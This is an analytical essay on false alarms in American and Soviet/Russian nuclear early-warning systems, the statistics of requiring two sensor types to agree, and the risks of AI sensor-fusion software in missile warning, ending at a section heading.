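Neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. NORAD's own screens were also clear because they received data by a different route, and NORAD staff could not see what the computer was sending to everyone else.

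Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes. No sensor had detected an attack, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts.

The alert still lasted half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat.

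Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. It had probably done the same on 28 May, when false numbers appeared for six seconds and nobody reacted.

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. Software installed after the first alarm failed to stop the false messages, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. This time the president's emergency aircraft did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

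Some doubt about the chip remained. In July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The National Security Archive notes that Brown's statement seems to conflict with the senators' finding that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, but suggests that later attempts may have failed.

Several changes followed:

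- NORAD added checks that a message had not changed on its way through the system, and a display of what it was sending to the other posts.
- The routine test message no longer included a number of missiles, and an alarm would sound at NORAD if a real warning went out.
- Officers at the Strategic Air Command had previously had to alert bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

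The last change would probably have prevented the bomber alerts of 3 and 6 June. Other weaknesses took longer to fix. In 1985, the system still used incompatible computers and its central command centre had no uninterruptible power supply, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985).

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the United States had come close to nuclear war. They were less sure that the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning.

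### Soviet training data, 1978 and 1979

The Soviet Union had similar accidents. On 13 January 1978, a commander at a radar site in the Soviet Far East ran its computer in training mode while showing the system to a visiting party official. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack set off an alarm that reached the General Staff. Podvig reports that the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

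In March 1979, a Soviet computer treated the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led commanders to begin the procedure for retaliation. The surviving accounts do not show whether officers dismissed these alarms by checking other sensors or by telephoning the site.

### Petrov and the satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet infrared satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it had reported five. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Investigators later found that the software had misinterpreted the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, probably sunlight reflected from high clouds.

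In the popular account, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by not reporting the alarm. Sweeney, for example, writes that Petrov's job was to alert his superiors so they could strike back, and that he decided not to. According to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), the story became popular in Western media in 1993.

Podvig accepts Petrov's description of his own actions but doubts that those actions decided whether there would be a war. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he explains that the computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Petrov's contribution was to call the next level and insist that the alarm was false.

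Chatham House treats it as uncertain whether the alarm was transmitted automatically. If Podvig is right, Petrov could refuse to confirm the alarm but could not stop it from reaching his superiors. That may also explain why he is quoted as saying he refused to pass it on.

The sources also disagree about what Petrov could check. His crew tested the equipment and found no fault. According to Podvig, they also looked for the missiles in the satellites' images, which did not confirm the launch. Chatham House says poor weather prevented a visual check and readings from other satellites matched the warning. An image without a missile would have been evidence against an attack only if it was clear. In either case, the images came from the same satellite system as the alarm, so they were not an independent source.

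Petrov doubted the warning largely because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles, and knew that the new system was unreliable. Chatham House adds that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he did not think such certainty was possible under those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

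Petrov prevented a war only if his superiors would have believed the satellites had he confirmed the alarm, and would then have launched on that evidence alone. Podvig finds no sign that they were preparing to do either. Even if they had believed the alarm, Soviet procedure required them to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. Chatham House says the false alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation, which is hard to reconcile with its acceptance that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on warning.

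Podvig's case is stronger, though leaders might not have followed that procedure in a crisis. He concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing. Petrov was also somewhat lucky because, as Forden points out, sunlight could have produced hundreds of false launch reports instead of five, and he then couldn't have doubted the attack on the grounds that it involved so few missiles.

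A high-level commission reported on the incident to the defence minister. The Soviet Union later added satellites that viewed the American missile fields from a second angle.

### Did the silence of the radars matter in 1983?

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says that Soviet ground radars, which were more reliable than the satellites, showed nothing unusual. Chatham House lists the lack of radar data among Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false, but Podvig's list does not include it.

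Judging by the timing, Petrov probably could not have learned much from radar. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) reports that the Soviet Union had planned over-the-horizon radars to detect launches on American soil, but that they failed because of technical problems. The remaining radars could detect missiles only as they approached.

A missile fired from Montana at Moscow, about 8,200 km away, would take roughly 28 minutes if it left the ground at full speed on the most efficient path. It would take at least about 11 minutes to rise above the horizon of the radar on the Kola Peninsula, in the far north-west of Russia. Sweeney writes that the supposed missiles would have hit about 23 minutes after Petrov made his decision. If so, he decided about five minutes after the supposed launch, when the radar screen would have been empty even in a real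 attack.

The radars' silence could have reassured officers later that night. As evidence at the moment of Petrov's decision, it was worth almost nothing.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway. It climbed to about 1,500 km, and the early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it. By all indications the Russian system generated an alarm, and news of the launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow. The news agency Interfax reported that Russia had shot the rocket down. This was impossible because Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

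Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site.

Russia still had eight or nine early-warning satellites, enough to watch the American land-based missile fields around the clock, and Forden infers that they showed no mass launch from there. But they could not see the areas where American submarines patrolled. The lack of a satellite warning was therefore evidence against a large attack from American soil, but not against the single submarine-launched missile that the rocket resembled on radar.

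Accounts differ on how senior leaders reacted. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his military commanders. Forden accepts this account and writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase. He reports that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it, and that some evidence suggests officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

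Yeltsin's statement is direct testimony, but he was a politician describing his own conduct in a crisis, and it lacks independent support. Even if true, it does not show that Russia was about to launch. The briefcase let leaders confer and issue a preliminary command, and there is no account of them issuing one.

Forden estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes. He gives the same estimate for June 1980, when the American bomber alert lasted 33 minutes, so his figure is at best rough. Norway later updated its procedure for announcing launches.

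### Sorting the cases

These incidents are often grouped together as sensor errors, but the sensors were at fault in only a few of them.

| Incident | Source of the report | What other sources showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | One radar | No other sensor available | Sensor detected something harmless |
| Soviet Far East, 1978 | Training data at a radar site | Not recorded | Computer or test-data fault |
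| Oregon, October 1979 | One radar | No second radar confirmed it | Sensor probably detected something harmless |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack | Satellites and radars clear | Computer or test-data fault |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Sensors and a forecast of the landing area | Later tracking showed impacts in Kamchatka | Real launch misread |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Corrupted messages | Satellites and radars clear | Computer or test-data fault |
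| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Infrared satellite and its software | Visual check failed to confirm it, too early for radar | Sensor detected something harmless |
| Norway, 1995 | One radar | Satellites probably clear, but unable to see submarine launches | Real launch misread |

The Oregon alarm is the clearest conflict between sensors, but those sensors were all radars, which rely on the same physics. Thule had no second sensor, and in the 1983 alarm the computer's assessment conflicted with images from the same satellites.

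None of these incidents is a clear example of the case dual phenomenology is best known for, in which an infrared satellite reports an attack and a radar that should also detect it finds nothing. In November 1979 and June 1980, neither the infrared nor the radar sensors showed an attack, but NORAD's computers did. Officers needed direct access to the sensor data to discover this. A second type of sensor would have helped much less if officers had received every reading only through those computers.

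In the two cases of real launches, more sensors would have confirmed that a missile existed, but officers needed to know where it was going or who had launched it.

### What is missing from the public record

Most known cases reached senior officials or leaked to the press. The public did not learn of the six-second false display of 28 May 1980 until more than thirty years later, when the National Security Archive obtained a memo that mentioned it. Podvig reports that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

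Cases where a second type of sensor stopped a false alarm are even harder to count. Hart and Goldwater found that the thousands of routine missile display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 all began with a real physical event or a change to a sensor. The senators do not say how often a second type of sensor settled the matter, so there may have been many such cases with no public record.

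Before June 1980, NORAD also kept no records of incidents in which computer faults sent out false data. Its spokesmen guessed that these happened two or three times a year.

We therefore cannot calculate from these cases how often sensors disagree, or how often officers resolve a disagreement correctly. All the known alarms ended without a nuclear launch, but none in the table came at the height of a crisis, when officers might have been more willing to believe them. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, but they remained almost unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive. And since neither country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, we cannot tell from the record how often officers would dismiss a real warning because one source failed to confirm it.

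## How much protection does a second sensor type give?

The public record does not show how often a radar has stopped a false alarm from an infrared satellite, so outsiders cannot measure the protection directly. A hypothetical example can still illustrate what that protection depends on. Suppose an infrared satellite network and a radar network each raise a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events, and each detects 95% of real attacks.

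### Requiring both networks, or accepting either

If the two networks' errors are independent, the chance that both raise a false alarm on the same event is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Officers who wait for both therefore get a thousandth as many false alarms as officers who rely on one. But they miss more attacks, because the chance that both networks detect a real one is only 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Officers who accept an alarm from either network catch 99.75% of attacks but get nearly twice as many false alarms, about 2 in 1,000.

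The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on independence. Suppose 1% of each network's false alarms have a cause that affects both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If $p$ is each network's false alarm rate and $\beta$ is the shared fraction, the joint rate is

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term, for shared causes, is 10 in a million, and the second, for coincidences, is just under 1 in a million. Together they come to about 11 in a million, so the second network cuts false alarms by a factor of about 90 instead of 1,000. If 10% of false alarms share a cause, the factor is only about 10.

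An officer judging whether an alarm is real also needs to know how rare attacks are, and Bayes' rule takes this into account. Suppose 10,000 harmless events a year could fool a sensor, and an attack comes once a century on average. One network alone would then raise ten false alarms a year and one real alarm about every 105 years. The last column of the table instead assumes a crisis week with a 1% chance of attack.

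| Rule | False alarms per million harmless events | Real attacks found | Share of alarms that are real, ordinary year | Share of alarms that are real, crisis week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Either network | 1,999 | 99.75% | 0.05% | 3% |
| Both, independent errors | 1 | 90.25% | 47% | 98% |
| Both, 1% of false alarms shared | 11 | 90.25% | 8% | 81% |

Even if the two networks' errors are independent, an alarm from both in an ordinary year is slightly more likely to be false than real. When the shared causes of error are included, more than nine in ten such alarms are false.

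In the crisis week, the same alarm is probably real, but only if the 1% estimate for an attack is right. If the true chance of an attack that week were 1 in 10,000, only about 4% of these alarms would be real, but leaders who believed the 1% estimate would still think an alarm had an 81% chance of being real.

### What makes both sensors wrong together

RAND, an American research organisation, explains that requiring both sensor types to detect a missile screens out false alarms that arise in only one of them. This check does not help if satellite and radar data pass through the same faulty computer. In June 1980, for example, corrupted messages from NORAD showed missiles as detected by its radars when the radars had found nothing.

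Both networks may also use the same list of expected launches. If someone leaves a research rocket off it, both will report an unexplained missile, and their agreement will make the report more convincing. Harmless launches could therefore easily push the shared fraction above 1%.

Cueing, or using one sensor's report to tell another where to look, links the sensors in a subtler way. It is often necessary because a radar with a narrow view cannot search the whole sky. But software may accept a weaker echo where a satellite has just reported a missile. If this raised the radar's false alarm rate for those events from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the joint false alarm rate would rise from 1 to 20 in a million. A radar crew that has heard about the satellite's report may also be more willing to believe a doubtful echo. Recording what the radar would have reported without the cue would help officers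 judge how much weight to give its agreement with the satellite.

Deliberate interference is harder to include in such a calculation. Clouds and meteors occur by chance, but an adversary could try to disrupt both networks at once, or the links between them. Years of peacetime data would be little help in estimating that risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, warned that cyberwarfare had increased the potential for false alerts, which computers had earlier made rarer.

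Officers also can't easily measure what fraction of false alarms share a cause. In the example, both networks would give false alarms together about once every nine years if 1% shared a cause, and once a century if none did. Ten years without a joint false alarm would be unsurprising in either case. Officers would need about 27 years without one to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence, and by then the sensors and software would have changed.

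Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, try to work around the shortage of data with a fault tree, a method engineers use for nuclear power plants. A fault tree shows which events could cause an accident, alone or in combination, with an estimated probability for each. They acknowledge that a complete tree would need far more information than is public, and that some interactions between components may be impossible to predict.

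### How a crisis can weaken the two-sensor rule

The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair as saying that during the Cold War NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. Marsh does not mention this rule and says that high confidence required two types of sensor. Both accounts could be right if intelligence rarely pointed to an attack in peacetime.

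Under Blair's version, intelligence that suggested an attack during a crisis would already count as one of the two indications, so a false alarm from either sensor network would be enough to provide the second. In the invented example, this raises the rate of high-confidence false alarms about 180-fold, from 11 to 1,999 per million harmless events. Even in the crisis week, only 3% of high-confidence alarms would be real.

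Under Bayes' rule, an alarm is more credible when an attack is more likely. But it is a mistake to give intelligence the same weight as a radar track. Intelligence that raises the estimated chance of an attack to 1% in a week does not make up for a missing sensor.

Blair also reported that NORAD worried about saboteurs and, in a crisis, would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a positive sign of attack. The rule had some logic, because an attacker might well disable warning sensors first. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that both the Soviet Union and Russia planned to destroy American satellites in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. But sensors can also fail for ordinary reasons during a crisis, and under this rule a power failure at a radar site could have counted as confirmation of a false satellite report.

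Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that both countries require two sensor types in calm periods but may act on one in a crisis. They admit that actual practice is uncertain, and that governments may want to keep it that way. If the assumption is right, the second sensor gives the least protection in a crisis, when a mistaken launch is most likely.

### When confirmation comes too late

The 90.25% detection figure assumes that both networks can detect an attack in time, but for some weapons one of them cannot. If radar detected only 10% of a certain type of attack in time, a system that required detection by both networks would identify at most 10% of those attacks in time, however good the satellites were.

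Barrett and colleagues' appendix gives estimates, taken from an earlier study by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, of how many minutes leaders would have to decide on retaliation before the attack could disrupt it:

| Country under attack and type of missile | Acting on one sensor type | Waiting for both |
|---|---|---|
| United States, intercontinental | 20 minutes (15 to 25.5) | 15 minutes (8 to 22.5) |
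| United States, submarine-launched | 3 minutes (0 to 5.5) | 0 minutes (0 to 2.5) |
| Russia, intercontinental | 16 minutes (9 to 23) | 11 minutes (2 to 20) |
| Russia, submarine-launched | 0 minutes (0 to 1) | 0 minutes (0 to 1) |

The first figure in each cell is the best guess, rounded to the nearest minute, and the range runs from pessimistic to optimistic. As in Marsh's timelines, American leaders would have had time to wait for a second sensor type only if the missile was intercontinental. Russian leaders would have had almost no time against a submarine-launched missile, even if they acted on a single sensor type.

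Those minutes also give officers time to find an error. The appendix assumes that first-level conferences on possible threats took an average of 3.5 minutes to settle, or somewhere between 1 and 6. If the times followed an exponential distribution with that average, about 40% of false alarms would still be unsettled after 3.25 minutes, but only 0.3% after 20.

Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calculated that the United States would usually have detections from both sensor types 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have no detection until 20 minutes before impact, and might not have both until 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. American radars stand far forward, while Russia's are closer to the targets they protect. American submarines could also fire from waters near Russia, and their missiles would arrive in 15 minutes or less. Russian submarines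 were not patrolling close to the American coast, so their missiles would have taken about 25 minutes. Closer patrols would reduce the American advantage.

Officers who required radar confirmation of a hypersonic glider would get it only in the last minutes of its flight. If a sensor were damaged, officers who still required both types might be unable to confirm any attack in the area that sensor covered. If they accepted one type, they would return to the false alarm rate of a single network.

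### How many warning satellites does Russia have?

Russia may have lost much of its satellite network. It rarely announces that a satellite has stopped working, according to a Swedish defence research report cited in Militarnyi's *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*, so analysts infer the satellites' condition from their orbits and radio signals.

Podvig counted four working satellites of the current type, Tundra, in January 2024. In *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system seems to be down to three satellites* (2025), a post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he concluded that one of them, Cosmos-2546, had stopped working in late 2024.

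He lowered the count again on 28 December 2025, in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system is not in good shape*. Two more satellites had apparently stopped making regular orbit corrections, one after March 2025 and the other after July. Only Cosmos-2552 showed no clear sign of failure, though it seemed to have missed a correction due in November.

Four days later he softened this conclusion in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). He had been tracking how many orbits each satellite completed per day, which had been a good guide to the health of the older Oko satellites. The Oko satellites had to keep to precise orbits because they detected missiles against the background of space. The Tundra satellites can apparently detect missiles against the Earth, so they may be able to drift further and still be useful.

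Jonathan McDowell found that the four most recently launched satellites, including Cosmos-2546, were still reaching the highest point of their orbits in almost the same place. Scott Tilley found that all four had begun shifting west together around September 2025, which looked more like a planned move than four separate failures. He also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. Podvig called these arguments fairly convincing and said he might have "jumped the gun", though he still thought the missing manoeuvres and the satellites' ground tracks suggested a problem.

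He expected the situation to become clearer within a few months, but little new evidence has become public. His status page, *Early warning*, lists four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. As of early December, the site's *Blog archive* showed no later post about them. A military launch in September probably carried a navigation satellite, according to *Soyuz launches milsat from Plesetsk* (Zak, 2026). The launch tracker Next Spaceflight listed the next Tundra launch only as no earlier than 2026.

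One satellite in this kind of orbit cannot watch any area all day. According to Podvig's status page, four could probably watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full planned network of ten.

The condition of some radars is also unclear, including the two at Armavir. Podvig's *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (August 2026) notes reports of an attack on the radar at Orsk three days after the May 2024 drone strike on Armavir, but it is not known whether the reported attack caused damage. Podvig could not tell whether the old radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, was still running or whether its replacement had entered service. Olenegorsk matters more for a nuclear attack because it covers approaches from the United States and the Norwegian Sea.

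### Does the loss make a mistaken launch more likely?

Podvig thinks the apparent loss of satellites need not cause alarm, because Russia relies on them less than the United States does. He explains this most fully in *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (2015), written after the last two Oko satellites had failed. Moscow had never been able to rely fully on confirmation by two sensor types, so Soviet leaders used the detection of nuclear explosions as their second check.

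If Russia still works this way, losing satellites shortens its warning time but does not remove the main barrier to a mistaken launch. Russia had no working warning satellites from late 2014 until at least November 2015, when it launched the first Tundra, and there is no public sign that this caused a dangerous false alarm. One uneventful year is only weak evidence, though, because serious false alarms are rare.

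Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, adds that the Soviet network only had to detect a large attack, not every launch, which is much easier. If a network had a 30% chance of detecting each missile, independently of the others, it would almost certainly detect several out of 100. But a gap in coverage can hide every missile launched from the same area, so the detections are not really independent.

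Podvig sounded more worried in 2000, when an article he co-wrote with Forden opened by warning that the decay of Russia's network was "heightening the risk of accidental nuclear war". His later papers argue that the military could adapt because the decline was slow and well understood. Operators who have lost confidence in a system may also be more sceptical of its alarms. He worried that American officers might believe a false but credible warning because their system was so good.

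This argument has limits. *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* says that losing warning capability would pose a dire risk if the loss were sudden and unexpected, or if officers discovered it during an attack. A drone strike on a radar is sudden, unlike the decline of the 1990s. Russian officers presumably know which of their own sensors work, so outside analysts' uncertainty does not by itself show that officers would discover a loss during an attack.

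Podvig also accepted in 2006 that Russia seemed to have the option of launching on warning in a crisis, though it could not rely on doing so in peacetime. In *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (2019), he wrote that outsiders do not really know whether it has that option today. He still expected the old procedure to apply, because better sensors do not change the distance between Russia and the areas where American submarines patrol.

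His case is persuasive for an isolated alarm in peacetime, but less so for a crisis. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues, citing Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, describes a rule that lets the system send an attack signal on radar data alone, with somewhat stricter criteria and a longer tracking time. Longer tracking can rule out a meteor or a passing satellite, but it cannot show whether a rocket that came over the horizon was part of a larger launch from American missile fields. Working satellites could help determine that.

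### Would more satellites solve the problem?

The United States plans to supplement its SBIRS satellites with infrared satellites in lower orbits. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a think tank that promotes American air and space power, argued for placing infrared satellites in several kinds of orbit. It said the existing satellites could not follow gliders after their rockets burned out, and that a few satellites in predictable orbits were easy targets.

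It also said that SBIRS could not detect such gliders at all, because they give off too little infrared, but the published calculations do not support so strong a claim. Even on Candler and Leyva's low estimate, SBIRS could detect a fast glider, though slower ones would be dimmer.

Satellites closer to the Earth should detect gliders better. Infrared brightness falls with the square of distance, so a satellite 2,000 km from a glider receives 324 times as much infrared from it as one 36,000 km away. A larger network of satellites also covers more areas in stereo, and the failure of one satellite is less likely to make it miss an attack.

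Adding more satellites may give less protection than adding a second sensor type, because satellites may share detector designs, ground stations and software built on the same assumptions about what a missile looks like. Suppose each satellite had a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and 20% of those false alarms came from causes that affected every satellite. The rate at which they all raised the same false alarm could never fall below 200 in a million, however many had to agree. If a satellite network and a radar network each had the same 1 in 1,000 rate but only 1% of their false alarms came from shared causes, they would both raise a false alarm about 18 times less often than that.

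Podvig raised a broader objection to upgrades in 2006, arguing that every new sensor and data link makes the system more complex, and that nobody can fully predict how the parts will interact. For example, some analysts had proposed placing sensors beside missile silos to reassure the other country that nothing had launched. If a sensor stopped transmitting in a crisis, that country might suspect tampering. Podvig would rather remove early warning from the launch decision altogether, and keep missiles off alert most of the time without revealing when.

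This would protect against false alarms better than any sensor could, but governments that want the option of launching before impact are unlikely to accept it. His objection also seems too broad when applied to satellites that measure something new. A plume detector can mistake a sunlit cloud for a rocket, but if a low-orbit satellite tracks an object through space for ten minutes after burnout, the object can't be a cloud. This tracking is useful confirmation even though both sensors detect infrared, provided their data reach officers through separate software. For a glider, it may be the only confirmation available before the last few minutes of flight.

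## What can go wrong when software settles the disagreement?

In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for AI software to combine satellite images, radar data, live video and intelligence reports into one picture of missile and space threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It should also give each alert a confidence score and send its results both to people and directly to other machines.

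The unit wants software that can run with an analyst approving each step, with a person supervising and intervening when necessary, or automatically. Bidders must show that their products are faster and more accurate than existing tools. Peck mentions no requirement for the software to show when the sensors contradict each other.

### What the Pentagon is building

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will need similar software on a larger scale. *Anduril, Palantir Join Golden Dome Software Effort* (Thomas, 2026) lists five technology companies working on the software that will link the shield's sensors, radars and interceptors. The companies hoped to have it ready for testing in the summer of 2026. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that command could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates.

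Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but argue that the government has not yet ordered the system's most important part. They found contracts for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules that connect a sensor's report to a decision to fire. This is compatible with Thomas's account, because software that carries data between sensors and interceptors still needs rules about which report to believe. Neither article describes what Golden Dome would do when radar and infrared sensors disagree.

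Nuclear warning seems to be changing more slowly. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in American nuclear operations as "clearly taking a back seat" for now, although the Pentagon has made some progress in using it for cybersecurity. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* has a more alarmed tone, but it is mainly about AI that predicts a launch before it happens, rather than AI that checks whether one has happened.

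Some projects do affect warning data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to remove false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (DefenseScoop, October 2025) reports plans for better classification software, including for upgraded early-warning radars. Those radars serve both missile defence and missile warning, so an error in the new software could affect both.

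An analyst can still reject a wrong answer from the software, but if the software itself releases warnings or assigns interceptors, a wrong answer takes effect unless someone stops it in time. The September request covers both uses, because the same alert could go to an analyst or straight to a command system.

### How a network learns to combine sensors

Engineers can inspect every number that goes into a result from Bayes' rule or Dempster's rule. A neural network learns from examples how to combine the sensor data, which makes it much harder to inspect how it reached a result.

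*Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification* (2024) shows the usual design, in a system meant to recognise drones with a thermal camera, an ordinary camera and a radar. The developers first trained a separate network for each sensor. Each network turned its sensor's data into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the network has detected. The developers then trained another network to decide from all the features whether the object was a drone.

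During training, software compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. How much the network relies on the radar depends on what worked in the training examples, rather than on a setting someone chose.

Few public tests use real missile data. In *Data Fusion for Space Object Classification using Human-Quality Artificial Intelligence Technique*, the software company Stottler Henke claims excellent results from combining real infrared and X-band radar measurements of missile defence targets, but gives no figures. Most published experiments on contradictory or damaged inputs use cars, videos or sound recordings. These experiments can show how fusion networks fail, but not how often a missile defence network would fail.

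### One score can hide a conflict

Suppose an object is equally likely to be a warhead or a decoy. The radar data then favour a warhead by 100 to 1, while the infrared data favour a decoy by 900 to 1. Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 1 for a decoy, or a probability of 90%.

If each sensor instead favoured a decoy by 3 to 1, the combined odds would also be 9 to 1. An operator who sees only "decoy, 90%" cannot tell whether the two sensors mildly agree or strongly disagree.

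The score may also be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it scores at 90% are correct. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested whether AI models remain well calibrated when their inputs conflict. They gave ten models a video, a sound recording and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asked a factual question about it. They then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about other things. The models could choose one of four answers or decline to answer.

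Human annotators judged that declining to answer was right in about 98% of cases where all three inputs had been replaced. Gemini 2.0, the most cautious model, declined in 81% of these cases, and VideoLLaMA2 declined in 15%. Gemini 2.5's share of correct responses fell from 96.5% with consistent inputs to 60% with all three replaced, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%.

Asking the models to reason step by step brought most of them closer to human judgement about when to decline. It also made most of them more confident, even when they were wrong.

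These models are old, and none of them processed radar or infrared data, so the percentages are weak evidence about missile software. But the experiment was well designed for this question because the three inputs started out similarly informative. People could identify the subject from any one of them about equally often.

### Attacks missing from the training data

Engineers building software that only has to recognise a missile launch have plenty of real examples to work with, because countries test missiles often and fire many more in wars. But there has never been a large nuclear attack on the United States, and there are few if any measurements of the decoys an enemy would use, so engineers have to simulate both.

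A network that classifies objects as warheads, balloons or debris usually assigns those three types probabilities that add up to 100%. If the object is a new kind of decoy, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, and the network may assign most of the total to a wrong type. Good calibration on familiar objects does not prevent this. *ReSUL* (2026), a study of networks that combine several sensors, treats detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibrating confidence as related but separate goals.

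The mix of training examples can also distort the score. Suppose engineers train a warning network on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. A score of 99% then means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the data. The earlier example had 10,000 harmless events a year and one attack a century, or a million harmless events for every attack, so an alert with a score of 99% would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real.

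Engineers can correct for this if they know how rare attacks are. Nobody knows that, and the answer changes in a crisis.

Better simulations would help, but the Pentagon's test office found in 2021 that the Missile Defense Agency's models lagged behind realistic threats. Collecting more data in flight may not solve the problem either. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes plans for the next American interceptor to refine its guidance software using flight and sensor data. Before a war, those data would come mainly from tests against targets the United States had designed. The software would also need retesting as it changed, because an earlier success might no longer apply to the current version.

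### Relying too much on one sensor

A network can receive data from two sensors and still depend almost entirely on one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five networks that combine camera and radar data. They damaged the input from one sensor at a time, using recorded driving data.

Two of the networks detect objects such as other cars. When Zhou and colleagues heavily blurred the camera images, the accuracy scores of both fell by about 25%. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered them by less than 3%. Another network estimates distances. Blurring the images multiplied its average error by five, while removing those radar points changed it by less than 3%.

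The networks' design explains much of this. The object detectors often use the image to propose where objects might be, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses an object, the network may discard the radar data that could have revealed it. A network that performs almost as well without its radar is resistant to radar errors, but it also gets little help from the radar when the camera is wrong.

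In missile defence, the bias could favour either sensor. A distant object may appear as only a point of light to an infrared sensor, so a network might learn to rely mostly on radar. A metal-coated balloon would then be an effective decoy even if the infrared data showed it cooling too fast for a warhead.

Faulty data can also do more harm than missing data. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found that combining a damaged sensor with a good one can give worse results than using the good one alone. It proposes a network that estimates how reliable each sensor is and gives less weight to doubtful data. When a sensor failed, this network's score on a scene-labelling test fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for a standard network. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) reports that partly corrupted data could also be more harmful than none for radio-frequency tags.

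*M3F-UAV* (2026) goes further by training software to detect a failed sensor and remove its data before fusion. This is reasonable when the fault is obvious, as with a blocked camera, but the software may remove the wrong sensor's data. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes a model that often attributed the fault to the images when the sound was corrupted. A version that took more account of context did better.

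If a satellite reports a launch and a radar that should see the missile finds nothing, the radar may be broken, or there may be no missile. It could be very dangerous for missile-warning software to exclude the radar as faulty, because that would discard the only evidence against an attack.

### Several models with the same weakness

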